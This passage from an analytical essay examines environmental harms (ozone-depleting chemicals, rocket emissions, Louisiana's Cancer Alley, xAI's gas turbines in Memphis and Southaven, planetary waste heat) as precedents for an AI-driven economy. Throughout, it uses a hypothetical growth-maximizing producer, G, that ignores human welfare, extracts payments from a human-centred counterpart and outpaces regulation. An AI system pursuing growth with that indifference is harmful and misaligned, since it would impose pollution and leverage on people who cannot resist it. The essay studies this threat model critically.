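The same study estimated benefits of $459 billion before counting any effects on health. Of this, $238 billion came from fisheries, $191 billion from farming and $30 billion from less damage to materials such as plastics, which ultraviolet light makes brittle. G has no use for fish or crops, so only the $30 billion would matter to it. That is about an eighth of what the treaty cost, so a growth maximizer would have had reason to oppose the treaty even though it was cheap.

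But some of the substitutes saved money, and G would have adopted those anyway. Many spray-can makers switched to hydrocarbons such as butane, which cost less than CFCs. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to solder them so neatly that they needed no cleaning. Nortel, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million on solvents and waste disposal.

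CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. Manufacturers moved first to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then to HFCs, which do almost none but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, governments agreed to cut HFCs as well. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing note *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Rich countries help poorer ones pay for these changes through the Multilateral Fund, which has received roughly $5 billion since 1991. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier rounds. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that $1.23 to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agreed sum is about two dollars a year for every million dollars of world output. Bostrom's point that people underpay for things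 that benefit everyone seems to hold even when the cost is very small.

### Why countries complied

A handful of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter. Governments could therefore regulate a few factories instead of hundreds of millions of fridges. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue and weren't very profitable, while the new refrigerants were harder to make and sold for several times as much. DuPont began to support international limits in 1986, after years of opposing regulation.

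Makers of substitutes have had a commercial interest in stricter rules ever since. In Bartels's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts*, the environmental lawyer Durwood Zaelke recalls that President Trump signed legislation on the latest amendment at the request of industry groups.

The United States would have gained even by acting alone. In 1988, the EPA estimated that cutting American CFCs would cost $21 billion and bring the country benefits of about $1.4 trillion if no other country made cuts, or $3.6 trillion if others did. Almost all of the estimated benefit was the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer.

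Other countries needed more persuasion. The treaty bans its members from trading CFCs with non-members and from buying products from them that contain CFCs, such as fridges. Each time a country joined, those still outside lost another customer. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics, joined in 1992 partly to protect its markets. China and India held out until rich countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. Every country eventually joined. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members restricted its exports, and foreign donors later paid its CFC factories to close.

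### Illegal CFC-11 in China

From 2010, the treaty banned nearly all production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount in the air was falling only half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia, but weren't enough to identify a country.

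The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, Rigby and colleagues used weather models and air samples from a South Korean and a Japanese island to trace much of the extra CFC-11 to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for 40 to 60% of the global increase.

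The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand companies and shut down illegal production. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or a quarter. The ozone layer suffered little lasting harm because the cheating ended quickly. But according to NOAA's 2022 assessment, monitoring stations cover too little of the world to show whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped.

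Catching and stopping the cheats required several decades of precise measurements, two stations that happened to be downwind, investigators willing to pose as customers, and a government able to close the factories. It also took about five years. A company that doubled in size every 2.3 years, as in the examples with H and G, would have grown to four and a half times its original size in that time. The Chinese foam makers were also small businesses that, unlike an owner of half the world's robots, had no means of resisting their government.

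Detection may get harder. At their November 2026 meeting, governments couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade. The WMO has warned that scientists are losing the ability to track long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

Some of the remaining emissions are legal. Companies may still use ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals such as plastics and newer refrigerants. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that governments allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Actual emissions are much higher, and could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years, according to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone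 layer* (2026). If the chemical industry grew, these emissions would increase even if every company followed the rules.

### Rockets and burning satellites

The treaty limits the production of listed chemicals, so it doesn't cover rocket exhaust. Rockets release soot and nitrogen oxides directly into the stratosphere, and those that burn solid fuel also release chlorine. Solid fuels appear to harm ozone the most, according to *Rocket Launches and Reentries Harm Earth’s Ozone Layer* (Stanley, 2026). More than 300 rockets went to space in 2025, a record. *New Inventory Tallies Emissions from Space Launches* (Scharping, 2026) reports that launch emissions quadrupled between 2020 and 2025.

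Revell and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 900 rocket launches a year in 2030 would leave the world with 0.17% less ozone than it would have without them, and that about 2,000 would leave it with 0.29% less. These figures are the total difference in 2030, and the loss wouldn't keep growing every year unless launches did. In *We fixed the ozone crisis once*, Gunn (2026) mistakes them for annual rates of loss and concludes that rockets will completely cancel the benefits of the Montreal Protocol.

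The effect is small so far. Global ozone is still about 2% below its level before CFCs, and if damage rises in proportion to launches, removing another 2% would take about 14,000 launches a year. If launches doubled every 2.3 years from today's 300 a year, they would reach that number in about 13 years. H and G might want to move industry into space to avoid overheating the Earth, but they would then have to choose fuels that don't damage the ozone layer.

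Satellites do further damage when they burn up on re-entry. Their aluminium turns into tiny particles of aluminium oxide, and reactions on the particles' surfaces can help chlorine destroy ozone. Ferreira and colleagues (2024) estimated that planned satellite networks could release about 360 tonnes of these particles a year, and that some might take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer. Decades' worth of particles could therefore already be sinking by the time anyone measured the harm. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites new research suggesting that space debris and feedstock leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

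### A producer that doesn't need the ozone layer

Every government that signed the treaty had citizens who could get skin cancer. G has no such citizens, and its economy can make everything it needs, so a trade ban wouldn't hurt it much. Higher earnings for the makers of substitutes would matter to G only if it sold them itself. Of the conditions that made the treaty work, only cheap substitutes would clearly remain, and G would use the ones that cost less than CFCs.

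Where the substitutes cost more, H, the human-centered company, could pay G, the machine-centered one, the difference, as the Multilateral Fund does for poorer countries. If the difference came to 0.01% of G's output, an H that started one ninth as large as G could pay it for more than 3,000 years. But the Fund covers only the extra costs of switching, and China and India accepted those terms partly because they also needed the ozone layer and foreign markets. G could demand more, up to the amount H would lose without a deal.

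H wouldn't have long to negotiate. If G restarted CFC production at the 1987 level and doubled it every 2.3 years, it would release as much in about fifteen years as the world produces between 1987 and 2065 in Newman and colleagues' model. H could protect some crops in greenhouses, since ordinary glass blocks most UV-B. But covering all the world's cropland at $50 per square metre would cost well over a thousand times as much as the whole Montreal Protocol, so G could demand an enormous payment to switch to a different refrigerant.

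## Sacrifice zones: Louisiana's chemical corridor and the Memphis data centres

Ozone loss would have harmed people in every country, which gave every government a reason to prevent it. Smoke from a chemical plant mainly harms whoever lives downwind, so a rich country can have fairly clean air on average and still leave a few towns badly polluted. The United States spends less than 1% of its output on controlling air pollution, but that figure excludes the cost of protection that some towns never received. Campaigners call such towns sacrifice zones because they are left heavily polluted for the benefit of people elsewhere. These towns give some idea of what it might be like to live beside G, the growth maximizer, because the plants' owners suffer little of the harm their plants cause.

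### Where the term comes from

The essay *Sacrifice Zone* traces the term to American ranching and land management. A rancher might let cattle trample the ground around a water trough so that the rest of the pasture stayed healthy. The idea spread to energy policy in the 1970s, when a US government report treated land as expendable if large-scale mining would ruin it, and activists turned the phrase into an accusation. San Antonio Current instead traces the term to officials dealing with nuclear weapons sites in the 1980s, and says the journalist Steve Lerner later applied it to "fenceline communities" beside factories and military bases.

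In *The right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment* (2022), David Boyd, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and the environment, used the term "sacrifice zones" for heavily contaminated places whose residents suffer devastating harm to their physical and mental health. One example is Kabwe, Zambia, where 95% of children have elevated blood lead levels from mining and smelting. Others include towns in rich countries such as Canada, Italy and the United States. He argued that shareholders gain higher profits from these places and consumers get cheaper energy and goods, while the dirtiest plants tend to be near poor and marginalized communities.

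### Louisiana's chemical corridor

Between Baton Rouge and New Orleans, the Mississippi is deep enough for ocean-going ships, and oil, gas and salt are close by. Standard Oil opened a refinery in Baton Rouge in 1909, and many chemical companies followed after the Second World War. They bought old sugar plantations, which ran back from the river in long strips, because a single purchase gave them a dock and enough room for a plant. Freed slaves and their descendants had founded villages beside many of these plantations. When the first wave of plants arrived, Louisiana still kept most Black adults from voting, so the villagers had little say.

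The corridor now has more than 150 refineries and petrochemical plants, and many residents call it Cancer Alley. Boyd reports that it contains seven of the ten US census tracts with the highest estimated cancer risk from air pollution. (He also lists Mossville as part of the corridor, but it is near Lake Charles, about 200 kilometres to the west.)

In its assessment for 2014, the EPA estimated that a census tract near Reserve, a mostly Black town in St. John the Baptist Parish, had the country's highest lifetime cancer risk from air pollution, at about 1,500 cases per million people, roughly 50 times the national average. Most of this risk came from chloroprene, a likely carcinogen used to make neoprene, the rubber in wetsuits. The chloroprene came from a plant that DuPont built on a former plantation in the 1960s. The Japanese company Denka took over the neoprene business in 2015. Boyd says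 chloroprene in the parish's air reached 8,000 times the EPA's acceptable level in 2020, but this can only have been a brief peak. According to a 2023 US government lawsuit, long-term averages at monitors around the plant were up to 14 times the acceptable level.

Ethylene oxide, another carcinogen, is more widespread. In February 2023, Robinson and colleagues measured its concentration while driving along 75 kilometres of the corridor. In three quarters of the places, it was high enough to give more than one person in 10,000 cancer over a lifetime of exposure. Their measurements exceeded the EPA's estimates in all 13 census tracts they compared.

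These are risks calculated from exposure, not counts of cases. The state's cancer registry shows no clear excess across the corridor as a whole, as industry representatives point out, but a real effect could easily be too small to show up there. Reserve has about 8,500 people, so a risk of 1,500 per million would mean about 13 extra cancers over a lifetime, in a town where more than 3,000 people would get cancer anyway. Terrell and St. Julien (2022) compared census tracts across Louisiana and found more cancer where toxic air pollution was worse, but only among the poorer tracts.

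Residents of Reserve began organizing after the EPA published an earlier estimate in 2015. Under a 2017 agreement with the state, Denka spent about $35 million on equipment that cut its chloroprene emissions by roughly 85%. Chloroprene in the air still exceeded the EPA's level, so the federal government sued, and in 2024 the EPA issued a rule requiring further cuts. In March 2025, under President Trump, the Justice Department dropped the suit. Two months later, Denka stopped making neoprene there, citing reasons that included weak demand and the cost of pollution controls. That July, Trump gave dozens of chemical plants, including some in Louisiana, two more years to comply with the 2024 rule.

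In neighbouring St. James Parish, residents have had more success against proposed plants. In 1998, Shintech dropped plans for a $700 million plastics plant after law students at Tulane University helped residents challenge its permit. But the company built a smaller plant elsewhere in the corridor, and Louisiana's supreme court made it harder for law students to represent community groups. Sharon Lavigne, a retired teacher, founded RISE St. James in 2018, and the group helped defeat a $1.25 billion chemical plant the next year. It has also fought a $9.4 billion complex planned by Formosa Plastics. A state judge cancelled Formosa's air permits in 2022 and an appeals court restored them in 2024, but Formosa had not built the complex by the end of 2025.

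Challenges to the overall pattern have moved more slowly. In 2023, residents sued St. James Parish, claiming that it had steered 20 of its 24 large industrial plants into two majority-Black districts. A federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed in 2025. The EPA also opened a civil rights investigation into Louisiana's permits, but dropped it in 2023 after the state sued.

### The Colossus turbines

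In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty appliance factory in South Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. The grid couldn't supply enough power in time, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. By the spring of 2025, aerial photographs showed about 35 turbines, none of which had an air permit. Local officials said temporary turbines didn't need one in their first year. Freed slaves founded Boxtown, one of the nearest neighbourhoods. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79%, though the average had barely changed. The city's tests in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they didn't measure ozone.

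In July 2025, the county permitted 15 turbines on condition that they use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. xAI was already preparing to power a second data centre, Colossus 2, from Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi. Mississippi's regulator told the company that it needed no permits there, because the turbines sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. According to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, the site had grown to 69 turbines by July 2026, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. By then, SpaceX had bought xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI.

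In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellites to compare nitrogen dioxide within five kilometres of the turbines with levels in similar areas farther away, and then with the same days and hours in the previous two years. From April to July 2026, the turbines raised the local level by about half. None of 656 urban locations in the United States had seen such an unusual increase since 2020. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it shifted with the wind. The two nearby power plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much to cause it.

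About 116,000 people live in the area where nitrogen dioxide increased most, two thirds of them in Tennessee. Of all the residents, about 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor is 25 kilometres away, so without the satellites the increase might have gone unmeasured.

Using an air quality model, Qiang and colleagues estimated that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, valued at $49 million. The estimate includes only deaths from fine particles that form from nitrogen oxides, and using a more recent estimate of how deadly such particles are nearly doubles it. Neighbours breathe the highest concentrations, but half of the deaths occur more than 150 kilometres away and 82% occur outside Mississippi, so most of those who die may not know about the turbines.

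The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. In June the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was one of only four advanced commercial models able to support national security work. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the government take part but ruled that it could not end the suit by itself, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

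Eleven days later, Brown also refused the company's request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports her finding that the turbines are not exempt from permits as "mobile sources". The company said it had relied on the state's advice, but Brown said the advice didn't bind the court. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Brown has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. Neighbours have also brought proposed class actions, including one over noise from the Southaven plant (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*).

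Mississippi's regulators have barred any more temporary turbines and set deadlines for removing the existing ones. Permission for the 14 cleaner turbines runs out at the end of 2026, but most of those without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) can stay until deadlines that fall between March and July 2027. If the company follows this schedule, the turbines still authorized in January 2027 will emit about 16% more nitrogen oxides per unit of electricity than the December fleet. The permanent plant under construction at the site will have to use SCR.

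### The national cost of powering data centres

Most data centres draw their power from the grid, which spreads the harm more widely. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assigned each data centre a share of the pollution from power plants in its region and added an estimate for backup diesel generators. *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated which power plants ran because of the extra demand and where their pollution went. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) used records of about 2,800 individual data centres.

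| Estimate for the United States | Early deaths a year | Health cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 2023 | 433 | $6.7 billion |
| Han and colleagues, 2028, slow to fast growth | 705 to 1,262 | $11.7 to 20.9 billion |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023, grid power only | 650 | not estimated |
| Muller, 2025 | not given | about $5 billion |

Greenhouse gas damage makes up 80% of the $25 billion figure in headlines about Muller's work. The rest equals about 1% of the data industry's contribution to GDP.

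In *A crash course on US air pollution*, Masley argues that readers of Han and colleagues' paper easily come away with an exaggerated idea of the national harm. Outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year, and data centres accounted for less than 1% of those deaths in 2023 on either estimate. Han and colleagues call the national impact modest and warn that their model is simplified, with emissions forecasts that reflect 2018 regulations. Masley still considers local harm a serious problem and names Colossus as the most obvious case.

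The harm from grid power is uneven too. Han and colleagues estimate that households in the worst-affected county bear about seven times the average cost. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. Qiang and colleagues found that the Southaven turbines do about as much total damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, because the grid still burns coal. So the company could have caused similar harm by buying grid power, but to different people.

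### Why the polluters didn't clean up

Cleaning up the Southaven turbines would cost little compared with what the data centre can earn. The turbines supplied roughly 600 megawatts on average in the spring and early summer of 2026, judging by Qiang and colleagues' figures. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres earn $10 to 12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 600 megawatts would bring in about $6 billion a year. Fitting selective catalytic reduction to new turbines and using it for 30 years would cost around $25 million a year for the whole fleet, or 0.4% of that revenue. Even if the company scrapped the equipment after one year, the cost would be about 4% of that year's revenue.

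Suppose a filter costs C and prevents harm worth D, and the polluter expects to pay for a fraction p of the harm it causes. A polluter interested only in profit installs the filter if pD exceeds C. At Southaven, D is about one and a half times C over 30 years, so p must exceed roughly two thirds. Only 18% of the deaths are in Mississippi, so a regulator who counted only those would reject the filter. A regulator who counted only the year or two that a turbine spends at the site would also wrongly reject it, because the filter (SCR) takes nine or ten years to pay for itself. For G, p is zero unless somebody makes it pay for the harm.

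The residents could pay for the filters themselves, but this would cost each of the 116,000 people in the most affected area more than $200 a year. Many of them couldn't afford it, and most of the benefit would go to people elsewhere. Moving away is also expensive. One woman who lives near the turbines bought her house for $79,000 and told Gaffney she didn't think the family could afford to leave.

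Developers know that such places are easier to build in. In 2020, a representative of a company planning an oil pipeline through Boxtown said it had chosen "a point of least resistance". Residents fought the pipeline, and the company cancelled it in 2021. Researchers often struggle to tell whether polluters chose poor neighbourhoods or poor people moved to polluted ones because housing was cheap, but in Reserve and Boxtown, residents were there before the polluters.

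The claim that bargaining power mattered more than affordability needs two qualifications. Denka removed most of its emissions with the first $35 million it spent, but gave the continuing cost of pollution controls as one reason for stopping production. Cleaning up completely can be too expensive for a single plant, even if its closure would barely affect the whole economy. xAI was mainly trying to save time. Waiting a year for a permitted plant could have cost it billions of dollars in revenue, far more than the filters. But cleaner turbines needn't have meant a long wait, since seven of the first eight at Southaven already had SCR.

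Some reductions in harm to health might also save money. Han and colleagues simulated moving one company's flexible computing work to those of its US data centres where electricity did less damage to health. This cut the health cost by 26% and the electricity bill by 2%, assuming that each site could handle up to one and a half times its usual load.

### How the gap between Black and white Americans narrowed

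Protection from pollution does not depend only on bargaining power. *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?* (Currie, Voorheis and Walker, 2023) combined census records with satellite-based estimates of fine-particle pollution from 2000 onwards. Black Americans still breathed dirtier air on average, but the gap narrowed considerably as the country's air improved. The Clean Air Act accounted for more than 60% of the narrowing, while changes in income and other personal characteristics explained little of it.

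The law had this effect because it sets the same limit everywhere, so the dirtiest areas have to make the largest cuts, and Black Americans were more likely to live in them. Residents didn't have to outbid a polluter or persuade a company. But Colmer and colleagues (2020) found that the neighbourhoods with the most fine particles in 1981 were generally still the most polluted in 2016, even though the air had improved almost everywhere. The law works best for pollutants that the government measures widely. Chloroprene has no national limit for outdoor air, and although nitrogen dioxide has one, no monitor was near enough to Southaven to check whether the air there met it.

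### If most people lacked economic leverage

When residents of these places won, they usually relied on the power of outside allies, such as a federal agency, a university law clinic or a national civil rights group. Those allies depend on a wider public whose work, taxes and votes still matter. If AI did nearly all the work, most people could end up like Reserve's residents, living on land that would be more profitable without them and with little to offer its owners. In *Environment* (2022), UN experts warned that pollution, climate change and the loss of species could turn the whole planet into a human sacrifice zone.

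People in today's sacrifice zones are small minorities within their countries, so most voters lose nothing by ignoring them. An advantage of sharing the danger is that if everyone's air were getting worse, a majority would have reason to demand a strict limit, like those governments set to protect the ozone layer. Whether they got one would depend on how much their votes still counted. In the Southaven case, the federal government sided with the data centre because it wanted the AI, and only a court's independence kept the lawsuit going.

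Legal protection would also have to come faster. xAI installed its first Southaven turbines in August 2025, the NAACP sued the following April, and most of the dirty turbines may be gone before a final judgment. If G doubled every 2.3 years, as in the earlier examples, it would have grown by 60 to 80% by the time they left. Qiang and colleagues propose emission standards that apply to a turbine wherever it goes, so its owner would have to fit the filter before using it. But as Critch conceded about protective laws in general, people could keep such rules in force only while they had some power of their own.

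## Waste heat: how much industry the Earth can hold

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat in its surroundings. A law can make G, the growth maximizer, fit filters to its smelters and turbines, but no filter can get rid of this heat. The electricity a data centre uses heats air or water almost at once, and the fuel a truck burns ends up heating its engine, its tyres and the air it pushes aside. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. If industry on Earth keeps using more energy, it will eventually overheat the planet even if it emits no carbon dioxide.

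### A hundredfold increase

The world uses about 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that is

20 × 10¹² W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.04 W/m².

Waste heat barely affects the global climate today. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much heat as waste heat adds. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap about 3.7 watts per square metre, which climate scientists expect to warm the world by roughly 3 °C in the long run. For waste heat to add that much heat, energy use would have to grow about 94-fold, to nearly 1,900 terawatts, which would take fewer than seven doublings.

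Warming from waste heat is easier to reverse than warming from carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. If the machines stopped, their heating would end immediately and much of the warming at the surface would fade within a decade or so, but G has no reason to stop them.

The heat that a terawatt of power adds to the Earth depends on its source. Fossil fuels, fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise stay in the fuel, so all of it is extra heat. Power that satellites collect in space and beam down is also extra, because that sunlight would have missed the Earth. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that would have arrived anyway, so they add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover.

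In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put this into an equation. If the planet reflects a fraction A of sunlight and the panels reflect a fraction Aₛ, then panels that absorb power P add heat

Q = P (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ).

With A = 0.3 and perfectly black panels, the extra heat is 30% of the power. This is a best case because it assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful energy. A panel that reflects 10% of the light and turns 20% into electricity would add about 1.25 watts of heat per watt of electricity in a bright desert that reflects 35% of sunlight, and half a watt on farmland that reflects 20%. A fusion plant that boiled water to drive a turbine, as nuclear plants do now, would release 2.5 to 3 watts. So solar power heats the planet less than fusion, but putting the panels in deserts to spare farmland gives up some of that advantage.

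### When the planet would become too hot

Balbi and Lingam, who study the conditions for life on other planets, wanted to know how long a civilization could keep growing before it ruined its own. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and has an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, so in their model an extra heat flow Q warms it by

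ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1].

At 3.7 watts per square metre, the formula gives 1.1 °C of warming. It leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour, which account for most of the difference from the 3 °C above, and Balbi and Lingam say it probably underestimates the warming. They applied it to the waste heat that an earlier study projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100 and got 0.36 °C, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in that study's climate simulations.

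They chose two danger points. The first is a rapid warming of about 6 °C, which ecological modelling suggests could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. The second is about 42 °C, when so much water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere that the planet starts losing its oceans to space. By their formula, waste heat would cause 6 °C of warming when energy use reached about 520 times today's level, and 42 °C at about 4,400 times. Starting from energy use in 1800, they found that growth of even 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable in less than a thousand years. They assume steady exponential growth but don't predict it. A civilization could stop growing or move into space.

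In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), Naudé applied similar physics to AI-driven economic growth. Following the physicist Tom Murphy, Naudé calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year from 18 terawatts, the Earth's surface would reach 100 °C in about 414 years. If artificial superintelligence raised economic growth to 35% a year, this would take 26 years.

For the second figure, Naudé assumed that energy use would grow 0.9 times as fast as the economy, but mistakenly used the full 35% growth rate in the final step. The stated assumption gives 30 years. The 0.9 is also a correlation, which measures how closely energy use and output move together, not how much energy a given amount of growth requires.

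In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) reached a similar result with slower growth. They calculated that the surface would reach 100 °C after about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1% a year, 333 years at 3% and 67 years at 15%, roughly the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity demand. Their formula corresponds to a starting temperature of −18 °C, which the Earth would have without its natural greenhouse effect. Starting from today's 15 °C shortens the 67 years to 62.

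The bigger problem is that the paper applies the data centres' growth rate to all the energy the world uses. If data centres alone grew by 15% a year from their present 60 gigawatts, they would take about a century to heat the Earth's surface to 100 °C. The paper does show that growth would reach the heat limit before fuel ran out. At 15% growth, the oceans' deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion plants could burn, would last about 147 years, more than twice as long as the paper's heat limit allows. The paper calls collecting solar power in space the obvious next step, and Smith may have an interest in that conclusion because he works for Blue Origin, a rocket company.

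The oceans would not yet have boiled away when the Earth's surface reached 100 °C. Naudé's figure for the waste heat at that point is about 220,000 terawatts. Even if none of it escaped to space, it would take nearly 80 years to heat the whole ocean to boiling point and more than 400 years to turn it into steam. People would have died long before that, so the distinction matters mainly if "boil the oceans" is meant literally.

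### The claim of a breach within 6.5 years

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, proposed that AI's waste heat count as a tenth planetary boundary. A group of scientists proposed the existing nine in 2009, including limits on climate change and species loss, to mark a safe range for humanity. Zhu and Zhu calculated that the world would cross a critical threshold within 6.5 years.

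1. The world is about 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming.
2. Warming it by 1 °C takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so 0.3 °C takes about 1.42 × 10²³ joules.
3. The Earth currently absorbs 2.19 × 10²² joules a year more than it radiates.
4. Dividing the second figure by the third gives 6.5 years.

None of these steps involves AI. The yearly surplus of heat in step 3 comes overwhelmingly from greenhouse gases, and Zhu and Zhu themselves call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". Data centres release about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ joules a year, less than a ten-thousandth of the surplus. Without that heat, the 6.5 years would last about five hours longer. (The carbon dioxide from their power plants is a separate and larger problem.)

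Zhu and Zhu also suggested that runaway growth in AI could shorten the countdown to four or five years. For waste heat alone to shorten it to five years, AI would have to release an average of about 200 terawatts over that period, which is ten times what the world uses and more than 3,000 times what data centres use now.

The world may well pass 1.5 °C at about the time they say, but because of greenhouse gases. Their method implies that the surface is warming by 0.46 °C a decade, when the recent rate is closer to 0.27 °C. But most estimates now put long-term warming nearer to 1.5 °C than they assumed, so the two errors partly cancel. The consequences are also much less certain than the "catastrophic, irreversible collapse" of ecosystems in their paper. Coral reefs and some ice sheets are in serious danger at 1.5 °C, and the risks increase with every tenth of a degree beyond it, but there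 is no good evidence that all ecosystems would fail at that point.

A boundary for waste heat is still a reasonable idea. It would become important once energy use had grown perhaps tenfold or more, and it should then cover all industry, because heat from a smelter warms the planet as much as the same amount of heat from a data center.

### How fast robots could multiply

The faster machines can build more machines, the sooner the heat limit matters. In 2022, US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add about $2.6 trillion of value. If everything they made had gone into more factories, they could have doubled their factories in about two years. If AI ran every plant as well as the best managers and workers do, doubling in a year or less seems possible.

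Estimating from the cost of robots gives a similar figure. A humanoid robot that was as productive per hour as a skilled person and worked far more hours might earn back its price in about five months. Robots also need factories, mines and power stations, which take longer to build, so the first doublings would probably take about a year. These rough estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, although people did nearly all the work of building them.

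Later doublings could be faster because things usually get cheaper to make with experience. Across the economy, costs have tended to halve for roughly every three doublings of production. If robots followed that pattern, starting from a doubling time of one year, they would double every six months after three doublings and every three months after six. Much faster copying is physically possible, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

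Energy would limit the number of robots sooner than metal would. If each robot ran on 100 watts, as a person does, 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion of them, or more than 12,000 for each person alive today. Together they would use about 10,000 terawatts, 500 times the world's present energy use.

If fusion supplied that power, the waste heat would be about 20 watts per square metre. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, this would warm the Earth by just under 6 °C, or about 16 °C if feedbacks amplified the warming as much as they amplify warming from carbon dioxide. Both figures count only the energy the robots use. If the fusion plants released 2.5 watts for each watt of electricity, the warming would be 14 °C even before feedbacks.

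Solar panels on the ground could hardly supply this five per cent, because clouds and air block a lot of sunlight and panels convert only about a fifth of the rest. Powering 100 trillion robots would require panels over more than half of the Earth's surface, nearly twice the area of all its land.

The next table shows how long waste heat would take to reach three levels if energy use started at 20 terawatts and doubled at a constant rate.

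| Doubling time | 3.7 W/m² (about 3 °C with feedbacks) | 20 W/m² (about 6 °C before feedbacks) | 100 °C at the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years (2.3% growth a year) | 200 years | 270 years | 410 years |
| 4.6 years (15%) | 30 years | 41 years | 62 years |
| 2.3 years (35%) | 15 years | 21 years | 31 years |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| 1 month | 7 months | 9 months | 13 months |

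The last column gives the date when there would be enough heat to keep the surface at 100 °C. The surface would reach that temperature later, because the oceans warm slowly. With a doubling time of one year, it would have warmed by less than 1 °C when waste heat reached 3.7 watts per square metre, with most of the warming still to come. People who waited until they felt the heat would have very little time left to act.

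If robots sped up as they gained experience, as in the example above, their waste heat would reach 3.7 watts per square metre in about three and a half years and the 100 °C level only nine months later. Even if the danger level for people were twice as high as climate scientists think, waste heat would reach it just one doubling later.

More efficient machines would postpone the heat limit further. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* estimates that chips typically use 100,000 times as much energy as Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit of information. If engineers could close that whole gap, computing could double more than sixteen times without using more energy, which would take 38 years at a doubling time of 2.3 years. Heavy industry has much less room for improvement. Aluminium smelters already use only about twice the theoretical minimum, so even perfect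 smelters could only about double their output with the same energy.

### Moving industry off the planet

Machines could escape the heat limit by leaving the Earth. Data centres are a natural place to start because, once running, they need no raw materials and send and receive only information. Zhu and Zhu dismissed the idea, partly because a vacuum carries heat away poorly and partly because launches use so much energy, but neither problem seems to rule it out.

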